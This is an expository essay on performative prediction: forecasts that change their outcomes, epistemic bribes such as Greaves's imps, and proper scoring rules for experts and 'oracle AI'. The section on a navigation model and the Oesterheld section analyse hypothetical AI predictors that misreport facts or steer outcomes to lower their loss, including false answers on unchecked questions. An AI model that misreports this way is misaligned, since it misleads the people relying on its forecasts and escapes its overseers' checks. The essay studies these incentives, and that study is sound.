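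Adding more propositions to her beliefs doesn't generally solve this. Suppose she can choose only from the eleven credences 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Each except 0.5 would be more accurate in one kind of weather than in the other, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, hypotheses about how her accuracy depends on the credence she adopts. Each new proposition she considers also gives her more credences to choose from, and the number of hypotheses grows exponentially with the number of choices. She can get definite expected values only by ruling out infinitely many of these hypotheses.

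Most people would readily rule them out if asked, because they don't think their opinions affect the weather. Anyone who uses a response function has likewise taken a view on how outcomes depend on forecasts. Caie's argument is therefore only a small problem for calculations like Alice's. It is more serious for the claim that consequentialism explains why ordinary credences are rational, because most people have never considered whether their opinions affect outcomes. S is an exception because its meaning alone determines what would happen with each credence, so the theory gives a definite answer in the case where its answer is hardest to accept.

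### Forecasts drawn at random

A forecaster who has to make many forecasts can also make her average forecast closely match the frequency of the event. In the example with a cut-off at one half, she could move her forecast a tenth of the way towards the latest outcome each time. Her forecasts would never settle, rising while the event keeps happening and falling once it stops. But each change is a tenth of her latest error, so her errors add up to ten times the net change in her forecast. That net change can't be more than 1, because forecasts stay between 0 and 1. After 1,000 rounds, her average forecast would therefore be within one percentage point of the event's frequency.

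She can now build a predictor that picks one of those 1,000 forecasts at random each time. Its forecasts also match the outcomes on average, although no single forecast would. Perdomo uses this construction with much more demanding tests than an overall average. A test c gives a weight to each combination of a person's features x and a forecast p, and the predictor passes if the average of

c(x, p)(y − p)

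is close to zero, where y is the outcome. If c is 1 for everyone, this compares the average forecast with the average outcome. If c is 1 for women and 0 for men, it makes the comparison for women only. Other tests check high and low forecasts separately.

Perdomo starts with existing methods for making a sequence of forecasts that pass a collection of tests. These methods work even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. People reacting to a forecast can't do anything such an opponent couldn't, so the guarantee still holds when outcomes respond to forecasts, however abruptly. After n rounds, the randomised predictor's error on the tests is at most of the order of 1/√n, about the same rate as for events that don't respond to forecasts.

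One of the methods handles jumps by using its past errors. For every forecast p that it could make next, it adds up those errors, giving more weight to the ones from cases like the present one and forecasts close to p. A positive total means that forecasts like p have been too low. The method picks a p at which the total is zero, or forecasts 0 or 1 if no such p exists. Since the weights vary continuously with p, the total can't change sign without passing through zero. This is the same argument as for a continuous response function, but it applies to the forecaster's own record of errors, so it works even when the response function jumps.

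Outcomes must still have a limited range, and forecasts can change outcomes but cannot change features. Each person's outcome must also depend only on their own features and forecast. This excludes traffic, where a driver's journey time depends on the forecasts other drivers heard.

The guarantee also allows forecasts that are badly calibrated at their exact values. For the event with the cut-off, a predictor could announce 0.49 half the time and 0.51 the other half. The average forecast is 0.5 and the event happens half the time. But it happens every time the forecast is 0.49 and never when it is 0.51, so someone who read the exact forecasts could predict every outcome. Perdomo's general guarantee for a finite collection of tests assumes that their weights vary continuously with the forecast, so they give nearly the same weight to 0.49 and 0.51 and don't distinguish between them. Someone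 who rounded the forecasts to the nearest ten per cent would likewise find them perfectly calibrated.

Perdomo proves that a predictor that passes suitable tests is also approximately stable. This is consistent with the result that this event has no stable predictor, because the rivals in Perdomo's definition see a person's features but not the forecast that the predictor has drawn. A rival who knows only that the event happens half the time can't get a loss below 0.25.

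This doesn't solve the problem for someone who has to decide what to believe about S. If she drew her credence at random and got 0.49, S would be true, and she could work that out if she knew her credence. Average accuracy is useful to a forecaster with a long record, but S concerns one credence at one time.

The school could use a randomised predictor that forecasts 0.59 for a random half of the students and 0.60 for the other half. Those just below the cut-off would get help and graduate 80% of the time, and the others would graduate 40% of the time. In total, 60% would graduate, almost exactly as forecast. But the school would treat identical students differently because of a random one-point difference in their forecasts, and half of them would go without help that doubles their chance of graduating.

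Forecasts that match outcomes on average can still have a high loss. Perdomo constructs an extreme case in which a forecast p changes the probability of the event to f(p) = p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and to p − 0.01 if p is higher, so no forecast equals the probability it produces. A predictor that randomly switches between 0.5 and a number just above it matches the outcomes on average and can pass the continuous tests to any desired precision. Its expected loss is about 0.25, which is about as high as any forecast's. A forecast of 0 or 1 would be wrong by one percentage point and have an expected loss of only 0.01.

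In this example, removing the last percentage point of error makes the event as unpredictable as a coin toss. An observer could not detect this drop in predictability from the predictor's records, because the outcomes look as if they were drawn from the forecast probabilities. Perdomo notes that the observer might even think the predictor had no influence. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as match them, and that people should reconsider which goals its loss function represents. One option is a loss that depends only on the outcome, such as one that falls whenever a student graduates. The school would then give every student a forecast below 0.6, and all of them would get help. But forecasts of 0 and 0.59 would achieve the same loss, so the forecasts would no longer tell anyone how likely a student was to graduate.

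## Greaves's imps: one false belief that makes ten others accurate

In most of the examples so far, a credence changed the chance of the event it was about. Greaves's paper also includes a case where a credence changes only the chances of other events.

Emily is walking through the Garden of Epistemic Imps, and a child is playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse nearby. They can read her mind, and each will come out to play with chance 1 − x/2, where x is her credence that there is a child in front of her. If she is certain that there is, each of the ten has a 1/2 chance of coming out. If she is certain that there isn't, all ten will come out. Emily knows all this, and she needs credences in eleven propositions: that there is now a child in front of her and, for each of the ten, that it will be outdoors in a few minutes.

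Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, work out her expected Brier loss, added up over all eleven. Her credences about the ten have no effect on anyone, so she does best to set each of them to the children's chance of coming out. Each then has a loss of (1 − x/2)(x/2) from randomness alone. Her error about the visible child adds (1 − x)², which gives

(1 − x)² + 10(1 − x/2)(x/2) = 1 + 3x − 1.5x²

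| Credence in the visible child | Credence in each other child | Loss on the visible child | Loss on the ten others | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (optimal) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.875 | 2.125 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 2.4 | 2.44 |
| 1 (stable) | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The stable credences are 1 for the visible child and 0.5 for each of the others, because the visible child is there whatever Emily thinks. These credences have the highest loss in the table, 2.5. If Emily denies that the visible child is there, her loss falls to 1.

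Greaves calls this offer an epistemic bribe and admits to being torn about it. Emily has conclusive evidence that the child is there, so presumably she should keep believing it. But if she does, she will be half a unit from the truth about each of the other ten children, when she could have been exactly right about them all. Under both the causal and evidential theories, she should take the bribe.

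### An error in one place and a gain in another

The coin forecaster could make the coin more predictable only by misstating its chance of heads, so the forecast that benefited was also the one in error. Emily's error is about a proposition that she can't affect. Her ten other credences match the chances exactly, so checking only her forecasts about the summerhouse would not reveal the error.

If she lowers her credence in the visible child from 1 to 1 − d, she adds d² to her loss on that child and reduces her loss on each of the others by d²/4. With four children in the summerhouse, every credence in the visible child therefore gives the same total loss. With five or more, she does best to deny the child completely, because this adds only 1 to her loss on the visible child, while the reduction in her loss on the others grows with their number. With a hundred children in the summerhouse,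 denying the visible child would lower her total loss from 25 to 1.

Konek and Levinstein note that this bribe makes Emily more accurate overall only under some measures of accuracy, although for any measure someone could construct a bribe that does. A logarithmic penalty, for instance, is infinite for a credence of 0 in something true, so Emily would do best with a credence of about 0.06 that there is a child in front of her, which is hardly more reasonable than 0.

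The total loss also depends on which propositions are counted. If Emily is coherent and denies that the child is there, she must also deny that there is a child there in a red coat. Each additional truth she has to deny adds 1 to her loss, and with two of them, denying the child would no longer reduce her total loss. But knowing that all ten will come out also makes her right about other things, such as whether at least six will. A longer list of propositions could therefore favor either denying the child or believing in it.

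Retraining leads Emily to give up the bribe. Suppose she has accepted it and then fits her credences to what she has observed, as the bank did with its borrowers. The child was on the grass and all ten others came out every time, so the best fit is a credence of 1 in all eleven propositions, which would have had a loss of 0 on those data. But once she is certain that the child is on the grass, the others come out only half the time, and her loss rises from 1 to 5. The next round of retraining lowers her credences in the ten to 0.5 and her loss to 2.5, and further rounds change nothing.

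She would reach the same credences within two rounds from any starting point, because the visible child appears in every data set and the other children respond only to her credence in that child. Perdomo and colleagues' convergence theorem doesn't cover her case. A change of 0.1 in one credence moves ten chances by 0.05 each, a combined distance of about 0.16, so the sensitivity is about 1.6, and the theorem requires it to be less than 1. Retraining still converges quickly because no credence affects its own target.

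### Judging the state instead of the act

Konek and Levinstein want to keep the view that accuracy is the basic epistemic good and still say that Emily should refuse. To do this, they distinguish the state of having certain credences from the act of adopting them.

Konek and Levinstein distinguish fitting the world to our desires from fitting our beliefs to the world. They take the idea from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who imagined a man shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list but margarine is in the basket, the man has made a mistake that he can't fix by editing the list. If the detective has written "butter", the mistake is in her notes. Konek and Levinstein apply the distinction even to God. If God's belief that there is light causes there to be light, the belief is valuable once it is true, but not because it brought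 the light about.

So they score Emily twice, once for the act of adopting a credence and once for the state of having it. The act gets the score in the table above, and if she cares only about accuracy, her best act is to adopt the one false belief that makes the other ten accurate. The state gets the accuracy it has with the facts held fixed.

That alone wouldn't condemn an Emily who had taken the bribe. By her own credences, she expects a loss of zero, just as the student who was certain of failing did. Konek and Levinstein therefore add a principle they call Deference to Chance. On this principle, if Emily knows the chances and her credences conflict with them, she should use the chances to estimate how accurate any state is. She knows that the chance of the child being on the grass is 1, so she should estimate her own loss at 1. She should also see that a credence of 1 in all eleven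 propositions fits the world perfectly, and prefer that state to hers, even though moving to it would raise her loss to 5.

Konek and Levinstein's rule is that a person is epistemically irrational if she prefers another state to her own, or ought to prefer one given her evidence. Emily passes only with the stable credences. Alice, who was up for promotion, passes only with 0.5, and Bob passes with any credence about his leap. In all three cases, the credences that pass are the honest fixed points. The rule compares states as a bystander would, and Konek and Levinstein liken it to the judgment of a pure observer, who sees no particular value in influencing what she is studying.

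The argument here relies heavily on Deference to Chance, which Konek and Levinstein concede isn't fully general. Someone could offer Emily a bribe to be wrong about the chances themselves. If she took it, she would defer to the wrong numbers and find no fault with her state. Her state could still fail the rule's clause about what she ought to prefer given her evidence, but that verdict would be based on the evidence and not on her own estimate of accuracy.

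Their best argument for leaving acts out of epistemic rationality is that it would otherwise cover too many of them. Building the Large Hadron Collider might make your beliefs more accurate, and so might reading your sister's diary, but you aren't epistemically irrational if you don't read it. They argue that adopting a credence for its effects is likewise a practical choice, even for someone who wants only accuracy.

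The drawback is that rational belief no longer gets a person as close to the truth as she could be. Konek and Levinstein reply that it is still a good means to accuracy "in the right way", and compare two strategies for buying your partner a birthday present. You could find out what she wants and buy it, or you could buy socks and give her a pill that makes her want socks. The pill may match the gift to her desire more closely, but that doesn't make it the better way to choose a gift.

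The comparison is persuasive about presents, but it fits poorly with a theory that treats accuracy as the fundamental good. If it matters how a credence came to match the truth, then closeness to the truth isn't the only thing being valued. Caie therefore describes their account as distinctively non-consequentialist, whereas they call it consequentialist because, on their account, the value of states alone determines which states are rational.

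Konek and Levinstein also accept that sometimes no credence is rational. If Alice's boss promotes her exactly when her credence that she'll be promoted is below one half, then whatever her credence is, she ought to prefer a different one. They don't think this counts against their rule, because practical choices can have the same structure. In their example, Betsy has two buttons that detect her preferences and pay money into her account. If she prefers one button, it pays $50 and the other pays $100. If she has no preference, one pays $10 and the other pays nothing. Whatever she prefers, she knows that she should have preferred something else.

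Roth (2026), in *You should believe and desire what would be best*, objects that the same bribes arise for desires. Suppose someone is putting presents into numbered boxes, and you can see that the first box contains a pile of mud. If you want the mud, the good presents will go into the even-numbered boxes, so you can want the right things from then on. If you don't, the presents will go into boxes at random. Wanting the mud seems as wrong as believing it to be a good present. But beliefs and desires have opposite directions of fit, so Roth argues that Konek and Levinstein can refuse the bribe for beliefs only by accepting it for desires.

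That overstates their commitment. Their theory evaluates acts by how well those acts satisfy desires, and it doesn't rank the desires. They can still refuse the mud, but they would need another reason, and a reason that worked for desires might also have worked for beliefs.

Roth also argues that anyone who separates what you should believe from what you should choose to believe must endorse some absurd beliefs. Suppose all the evidence shows that your friend Artie is a murderer, but you don't believe it and you know that you don't. The sentence "Artie is the murderer and I don't believe it" is then true and well supported, so it seems that you should believe it. This objection is weaker against Konek and Levinstein than against a rule of believing whatever is true. Under their rule, your present state is irrational, but so is believing the whole sentence, because believing its first half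 would make its second half false. The rational state is to believe that Artie did it and reject the sentence.

### Ratifying the bribe, or accepting it

James Joyce's proposal, discussed in the bank run example, keeps more of consequentialism because it excludes only rival credences that aren't ratifiable, meaning that they wouldn't look best to someone who had adopted them. If Emily took the bribe, she would know that the child was there, so a credence of 1 would look better to her than her credence of 0. The bribe therefore isn't ratifiable, so it can't count against the honest credences.

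This works only if Emily holds the children's behaviour fixed when she looks back at her choice. If she let their behaviour change with her credences, returning to the honest credences would raise her loss from 1 to 2.5, so she would reject them and ratify the bribe. Joyce therefore also needs a comparison with the facts held fixed, though he uses it to screen the options rather than rank them.

The ranking can still go wrong after the screening. In a variant of the story, the first proposition is "I will enjoy this walk", and Emily's chance of enjoying it equals her credence that she will. The summerhouse children respond to that credence as before. If she is certain that she will enjoy the walk, she does, and her total loss is 2.5. If she is certain that she will be miserable, she is, all ten children come out, and her loss is 0. Both sets of credences are honest and ratifiable, so both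 pass the screening, and the gloomy set has the lower loss. Joyce's rule would then require Emily to be certain of a miserable walk because that certainty makes the ten children's behaviour easier to predict.

Richard Pettigrew accepts that Emily should deny that the child is there, and attributes our resistance to the rule of thumb that credences should fit the evidence. Roth tests this explanation on the sentence about Artie. The evidence supports that sentence, so if our intuitions followed the rule of thumb, believing it should seem acceptable, but it seems terrible. Pettigrew could answer that we consider the evidence a person would have after forming the belief, which would count against the sentence. That revision seems fair, and it still explains why we recoil from Emily's bribe, since the child would still be in plain view after she formed her belief.

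But accepting the bribe undercuts some of Pettigrew's own results. He had argued from accuracy for several norms, including the Principal Principle. An Emily who takes the bribe violates that principle, because she has a credence of 0 that the child is there while knowing that the chance is 1. Caie adds that consequentialism can also require people to violate conditionalization, the standard rule for updating credences on new evidence, which Pettigrew had also defended on grounds of accuracy. Pettigrew could keep these norms for ordinary cases, in which beliefs don't affect the facts. They would then be useful generalisations about how to be accurate rather than requirements on every rational person.

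Roth's solution lies between these positions. Roth holds that you should believe what it would be best to believe, judged by how things would be if you believed it, but that causing other good beliefs does not make a belief better. Roth calls the second part Local Value. It resolves the imps case because a credence of 0 that the visible child is there would be wrong, and it gets no credit for making the ten beliefs about the children in the summerhouse accurate.

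Local Value still lets a belief take credit for making itself true, and Roth accepts this. In a case like Bob's leap, Roth allows either belief, that you will make the jump or that you will fail. Roth discusses beliefs, not credences, but the idea carries over if we score each credence only on its own proposition, with that proposition's chance responding to it. The four proposals then come apart as follows, supposing that the coin from earlier responds to a person's credence as it did to the forecast:

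| Proposal | Visible child | Coin landing heads | Enjoying the walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Konek and Levinstein | 1 | 0.75 | Any credence |
| Joyce | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Pettigrew | 0 | 0.833 | 0 |
| Roth, extended to credences | 1 | 0.833 | 0 or 1 |

Konek and Levinstein's rule is the only one that never rewards a credence for its effects, so it doesn't determine which walk Emily should expect. Roth's rule blocks trades between propositions but allows the exaggeration that made the coin easier to predict. Anyone who objects to both the trades and the exaggeration has to hold the facts fixed for every proposition, including the one the credence is about.

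### A predictor scored on many questions

Machine learning models usually answer many questions and receive a single score, so they can be in Emily's position. Suppose a navigation company's model forecasts every morning whether a bridge is open and whether each of ten nearby streets will be clear at nine o'clock. The bridge is always open. If the model says so, each street has an even chance of being clear. If it reports that the bridge is closed, drivers avoid the area and all ten streets are clear. (The example is invented, with numbers copied from Emily's.)

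An honest model has an average loss of 0.23 per question, and a model that is always wrong about the bridge averages 0.09. A manager who chose by average loss would pick the second. The definitions of Perdomo and colleagues already allow for this, because they let a forecast about one item affect the data on another.

Retraining on the company's logs would correct the false report, because the bridge is open in all of them. A procedure that deployed several models and kept the one with the lowest total loss would preserve the false report. Whether a more gradual search found it would depend on the starting point. Lowering the forecast for the bridge from 1 to 0.99 reduces the total loss by only 0.00015, too little to detect among the random jams. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the loss by about 0.17. A search that started from an honest model might therefore stay there for a long time,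 while one that started from a poor model could end up reporting that the bridge is closed.

The first step improves accuracy so little only because the streets start at even odds, where a small change in the chance hardly affects how predictable they are. Suppose instead that each street's chance of being clear is 0.6 after an honest report and rises linearly to 0.9 after a report that the bridge is closed. Lowering the forecast for the bridge from 1 to 0.99 then adds 0.0001 to the error on the bridge and reduces the total error on the streets by about 0.006, so even a cautious search would start to move away from the honest forecast.

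The company could give the bridge more weight in the score. With even odds on the streets, any weight above 2.5 makes the honest forecast the best one. With the other numbers, no weight completely removes the incentive to misreport. At a weight of 10, the best forecast for the bridge is still about 0.97 instead of 1. Scoring the bridge forecast on the bridge alone, an approach similar to Local Value, would end this trade, but if a street's forecast affected that street, exaggerating it could still improve its score.

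The company can catch the false report by checking the model's answers one by one, because it can easily find out whether the bridge is open. This doesn't work if the false answer is to a question that nobody checks. An unscored answer adds nothing to the loss however wrong it is, so the false answer would lower the total loss if it made even one street easier to predict.

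## An expert paid by a proper scoring rule

An employer can choose how to pay a forecaster. If her forecasts influence outcomes, the employer might look for a scoring rule under which the honest forecast still earns the most. Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether such a rule exists. They had in mind both human experts and "oracle AI", a proposed kind of system that makes forecasts but doesn't pursue goals of its own. In their model, the expert knows the response function f and makes the forecast with the highest expected score. The employer doesn't know f, so the rule has to work for many possible response functions.

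### Learning and steering in one formula

For a yes-or-no event, a curve can represent any proper scoring rule. Let G(q) be the expected score of an expert who reports q when the event has probability q. If the score is minus the Brier loss, then G(q) = −q(1 − q). This curve is lowest at one half, where the outcome is hardest to predict, and rises towards both ends. An expert who reports p when the probability is q gets

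S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p)

where g(p) is the slope of G at p. This is the height, at q, of the straight line that touches the curve at p. A strictly proper rule has a curve that bends upwards everywhere, so the line lies below the curve except where they touch. For a fixed q, she therefore does best to report p = q.

When the probability is f(p), changing the report changes both p and q. Oesterheld and colleagues show that her expected score then changes at the rate

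g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p)

The learning term, before the plus sign, pulls the report towards the probability that the report produces, and pulls harder where the curve bends more sharply. The steering term, after the plus sign, is the expert's gain from moving the outcome. It is the sensitivity f′(p) times g(p), where g(p) is how much her score rises per unit increase in the event's probability, with her report fixed at p. With the Brier loss, g(p) = 2p − 1, so she gains when the event becomes more likely if she has reported more than one half, and when it becomes less likely if she has reported less.

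The learning term is zero at a fixed point, so a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 can be optimal only if the steering term is also zero. This requires f or G to have zero slope there.

Suppose that the fixed point is 0.6 and the response function is a straight line with slope α, so f(p) = 0.6 + α(p − 0.6). An honest report has an expected Brier loss of 0.24 whatever the slope is. The best report depends on the slope:

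| Slope α | Optimal report | True probability | Error | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.240 |
| 0.1 | 0.613 | 0.601 | 0.011 | 0.240 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.6125 | 0.0375 | 0.239 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.200 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.100 |

At first, the error grows faster than the slope. Raising the slope from 0.1 to 0.4 makes the error about ten times as large, because a higher report also increases what the expert gains from a more likely event. Above a slope of about 0.44, the report stays at its maximum of 1, and the error shrinks because the event's probability moves closer to the report. But the expert's effect on that probability keeps growing. At a slope of 0.75, her report is off by only ten percentage points, but it has raised the event's probability from 0.6 to 0.9.

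The expert gains little by misreporting when the slope is small. At a slope of 0.25, misreporting by almost four percentage points lowers her expected loss by only 0.001, so a small disincentive might be enough to deter her.

### Every strictly proper rule fails for some response

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem, not just the Brier loss. For any such rule and any point strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a response function that has a sensitivity below 1 and that point as its only fixed point, but under which some dishonest report scores higher than the honest one.

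The proof starts from a world in which the event always has whatever probability the expert reports. Every report is honest in that world, but because G is strictly convex, some report scores higher than the chosen fixed point. The next step weakens the expert's influence very slightly, so that only the chosen point remains fixed. The other report is no longer quite honest, but its score hardly changes, so it still scores higher than the honest report.

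The fair coin that followed forecasts closely was a case of this kind. The steering term is zero at the coin's fixed point of 0.5 only because 0.5 is the worst possible report.

To see how common such response functions are, Oesterheld and colleagues suppose that f is drawn at random from a smooth distribution, such as a Gaussian process, a standard model of random curves. Then, with probability 1, no optimal report strictly between 0 and 1 is a fixed point. With two outcomes, an exception would require f to be flat at its fixed point or the fixed point to be at the minimum of G, and each of these has probability 0.

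This result depends heavily on the choice of distribution. A response function under which the forecast has no effect on the outcome also has probability 0 under these assumptions, yet weather forecasts have no effect on the weather. The theorem also concerns only exact honesty. With a fixed point of 0.6 and a slope of 0.01, the optimal report would be wrong by a tenth of a percentage point, which is too small to matter to most employers.

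### How large the error can be

At an optimal report, the expert can't gain by moving towards the true probability, so the steering term must at least cancel the learning term, which limits her error. If the sensitivity is at most L, the slope of G is at most M in absolute value, and that slope changes at a rate of at least γ, then the error is at most LM/γ.

For the Brier loss and a yes-or-no event, M is 1 and γ is 2, so the error is at most half the sensitivity. A sensitivity of 0.1 can therefore cause an error of up to five percentage points. Oesterheld and colleagues compared this bound with the optimal reports for straight-line response functions with slopes from 0 to 1. The worst error equaled the bound for slopes up to 0.5. For steeper slopes, the worst error fell, as it does in the table.

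Someone who has seen the report can tighten the bound on its error to the sensitivity times its distance from one half. If an expert reports 0.55 and the sensitivity is at most 0.4, the true probability is within two percentage points of her report. Extreme reports deserve more suspicion, since at the same sensitivity a report of 1 could be wrong by 20 points.

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the expert gave to the actual outcome. It has a lower worst-case error than the Brier loss, about 0.22 times the sensitivity. Its infinite penalty for mistaken certainty discourages the most extreme exaggerations. With a fixed point of 0.6 and a slope of 0.5, the optimal report is 0.82 and the true probability is 0.71, compared with 1 and 0.8 under the Brier loss. Developers train large language models on the equivalent loss, cross-entropy.

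An expert's report can be further from the fixed point than from the true probability. If the report is a distance d from the fixed point, the true probability is at most Ld from the fixed point, so the error is at least (1 − L)d. Dividing the upper bound on the error by 1 − L therefore gives an upper bound on d. For the biased coin, which has a sensitivity of 0.2, the optimal forecast is within 0.125 of the stable one. The general theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gave a bound of 0.2, and the actual distance is 0.083.

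As the sensitivity approaches 1, this bound becomes useless, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no better bound exists. In an example based on theirs, f(p) is 0.024 + 0.97p for reports up to 0.8, and stays at 0.8 for higher reports. The only fixed point is 0.8, where the expected Brier loss is 0.16. But if the expert reports 0, the event's probability and her expected loss are both 0.024. Her report is off by only 2.4 percentage points, so her record would look excellent, even though she has made a likely event very unlikely.

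### Small errors at extreme stakes

The bound on the error depends on the ratio of the curve's slope to the rate at which it bends. Oesterheld and colleagues use a rule that keeps this ratio small everywhere. They let G(p) be proportional to an exponential, e^(Kp), so the curve bends K times as fast as it rises. The expert's error is then at most L/K, and the employer can make it as small as she likes by choosing a large K. (The published proof uses half the K that its own inequality requires, which would allow twice the intended error. The theorem still holds, because K has no upper limit.)

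With a fixed point of 0.6, a slope of 0.4 and K = 40, the expert reports 0.617 and the true probability is 0.607. Her error is one percentage point, compared with 12 under the Brier loss.

However, the cost of a misreport of a given size grows exponentially with the true probability q of the event, in proportion to e^(Kq). With K = 40, the same misreport costs about 790 times as much when q is two thirds as when it is one half. If it costs one cent at a probability of 0.25, it costs almost five million dollars at 0.75. Oesterheld and colleagues consider such payments unrealistic for a human expert. They also expect that an AI trained on this rule might predict much worse at low probabilities, where errors are barely penalized.

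They prove that every rule with the same guarantee has stakes that grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. Their formula is weak at moderate precision. For a sensitivity of 0.4 and probabilities between 0.25 and 0.75, it doesn't require the stakes to vary at all when the error limit is one percentage point, but it requires them to vary by a factor of more than three million when the limit is a tenth of a point. At that smaller limit, the exponential rule's stakes would vary by a factor with 87 digits, so a much less extreme rule might exist, but an employer still couldn't use it.

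The employer can't stop the expert from choosing among fixed points, however large K is. The exponential curve rises all the way from 0 to 1, so the expert always prefers the event to be more likely. In the bank run, the expert would report about 0.9. A mirror image of the rule would make her report about 0.1.

### Three or more outcomes

For events with three outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Suppose an expert forecasts a race between candidates A, B and C. Her possible reports form a triangle, and G is now a surface above it. All honest reports along a contour line of this surface score equally well, and the expert gains if the outcome probabilities move to a higher contour line.

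With two outcomes, an expert who wants to raise the probability of an event has to misreport that same probability. The more sharply the curve bends, the more expected payment she loses by doing this. With three outcomes, she may be able to make the outcome easier to predict by misreporting in a different direction, along a contour. For example, exaggerating A's lead over B might drive B's supporters to C and make C's victory easier to predict.

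A scoring rule penalises a sideways misreport only to the extent that the contour bends. Making the surface steeper doesn't help, because it raises the penalty and the gain from moving uphill by the same factor. Contours also can't bend sharply everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues draw a circle in the middle of the triangle and take a contour that surrounds and touches it. At the point of contact, the contour can't bend more sharply than the circle. They then construct a response function that moves the outcome uphill as the report moves sideways along this part of the contour. As a result, a report with at least a certain error scores higher than any more accurate report.

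The minimum error in this proof is only about 0.013 times the sensitivity, or half a percentage point for a sensitivity of 0.4. So despite the theorem, some rule might keep errors to one or two percentage points when there are many outcomes, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't offer one.

They measured how badly the Brier loss performs with five outcomes, using 1,000 random response functions. To build each function, they drew five random sets of probabilities, one for each outcome, and averaged them, weighting each set by the forecast probability of its outcome. They abandoned 52 runs that took longer than two minutes, leaving 948.

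| Distance from the optimal report | Mean | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the true probabilities | 0.100 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| To the fixed point | 0.152 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

These are straight-line distances between lists of five probabilities. A distance of 0.1 could mean that the expert overstates one outcome by seven percentage points and understates another by seven. Errors tended to be larger when the sensitivity was higher (a correlation of 0.31) and when the fixed point was further from giving all five outcomes equal probability (a correlation of 0.41).

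The simulation shows that substantial errors are common among functions of this kind, but it gives no reason to think real audiences respond as these functions do. All the functions were linear, and the reported averages imply a mean sensitivity of about 0.56, which is a lot of influence for a forecaster. The abandoned runs may also have differed from the others.

### Audits and repeated outcomes

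An employer could also punish dishonesty directly. Chan studied an expert who faces audits as well as a scoring rule. For instance, investigators might subpoena a financial institution's documents to find out whether it misreported a figure. In the model, an audit is more likely to expose a larger misreport, and the penalty for exposure is fixed. If p₀ is the event's probability before any forecast, the expected penalty for reporting p is (k/2)(p − p₀)², where k measures how strict the audits are.

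One of Chan's two response functions, αp + (1 − α)p₀, is the straight line from the table, with p₀ as its fixed point. With the Brier loss and sufficiently strict audits, the optimal report is

p₀ + α(2p₀ − 1)/(k + 2 − 4α)

or the nearer end of the scale if this falls outside it. For p₀ = 0.6 and α = 0.4, the expert reports 0.8 without audits, 0.633 when k is 2 and 0.608 when k is 10. Stricter audits bring her closer to 0.6, but she never quite reaches it. The audit penalty is a square, so, as with the coin, a small enough exaggeration always pays. Chan proves that the same happens with every strictly proper rule unless p₀ is 0, 0.5 or 1.

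Chan proposes paying the expert a fixed salary and keeping the audits. The outcome then no longer affects her pay, so she has no reason to steer it, and any misreport only adds to her expected penalty. But accurate reporting then depends entirely on the auditors, who must be able to tell how far the report is from p₀. Chan acknowledges that an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as an accurate one, and that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. A fixed salary also gives the expert no reason to find out the probability.

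In Chan's other response function, extreme forecasts move the event's probability towards 0.5, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because a forecaster has predicted that the candidate will win. If p₀ is 0.8, a forecast of 0.8 lowers the probability to 0.69. The fixed point is about 0.73, but Chan counts 0.8 as the honest report because it was the probability before the forecast. A salaried expert under audit would therefore publish a forecast that was 11 percentage points too high by the time anyone acted on it.

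*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proposes a way to score only the expert's error. Steering pays because it lowers the randomness part of the expected Brier loss, so the employer needs to separate that part from the penalty for error, (p − q)². One outcome isn't enough for this, but several outcomes that follow the same forecast are. Suppose that the expert forecasts p, and the event then happens in a share s of n independent trials. The employer charges her

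(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

On average, this equals the penalty for error alone, even if n is only 2. For example, a forecast of 0.8 in the earlier family with slope 0.4 produces a true probability of 0.68. If the employer observes two trials, the possible charges are:

| Times the event happens | Probability | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4624 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.4352 | −0.16 |
| 0 | 0.1024 | 0.64 |

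The expected charge is 0.0144, the square of her 0.12 error. An honest forecast of 0.6 has an expected charge of zero, so it is better than every other report. Individual charges are noisy, and some are negative, but this doesn't affect which report is best on average.

The method works for any response function that has a fixed point. It also makes the expert indifferent between fixed points, so she would have no reason to prefer a forecast of 0.9 to one of 0.1 in the bank run. But it requires at least two independent outcomes that have the same probability when the forecast is the same. A lender with many similar applicants might have such outcomes, whereas someone forecasting a presidential election has only one outcome to score.

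### Measuring influence

How much this matters depends on how sensitive outcomes are to forecasts. For a yes-or-no event and the Brier loss, an optimal report can be wrong by five percentage points only if the sensitivity is at least 0.1. An employer could measure the sensitivity by randomly announcing a forecast of 0.55 in some cases and 0.65 in others. If the sensitivity were 0.1, the event would happen one percentage point more often after the higher forecast. Detecting a difference that small would take about 38,000 cases in each group by the usual standards for a statistical test. A large website could run such an experiment quickly, but a central bank that publishes four inflation forecasts a year could not.

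Mendler-Dünner and colleagues ran a randomised experiment of this sort on web search in 2024. They used a browser extension to estimate how a result's position on the page affects clicks, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe. The aim was to measure the search engine's performative power, which is how far a platform could change its users' behaviour by changing its algorithm.

A search engine ranks results by a predicted score. If two neighbouring results have nearly equal scores, a slight change in one score can swap them, which changes how many people click on each. The engine could make many other changes, some with larger effects, so the effect of a swap is a lower bound on its performative power, and a small effect would not show that the engine had little power. The bound assumes that what one user sees doesn't affect what another user does.

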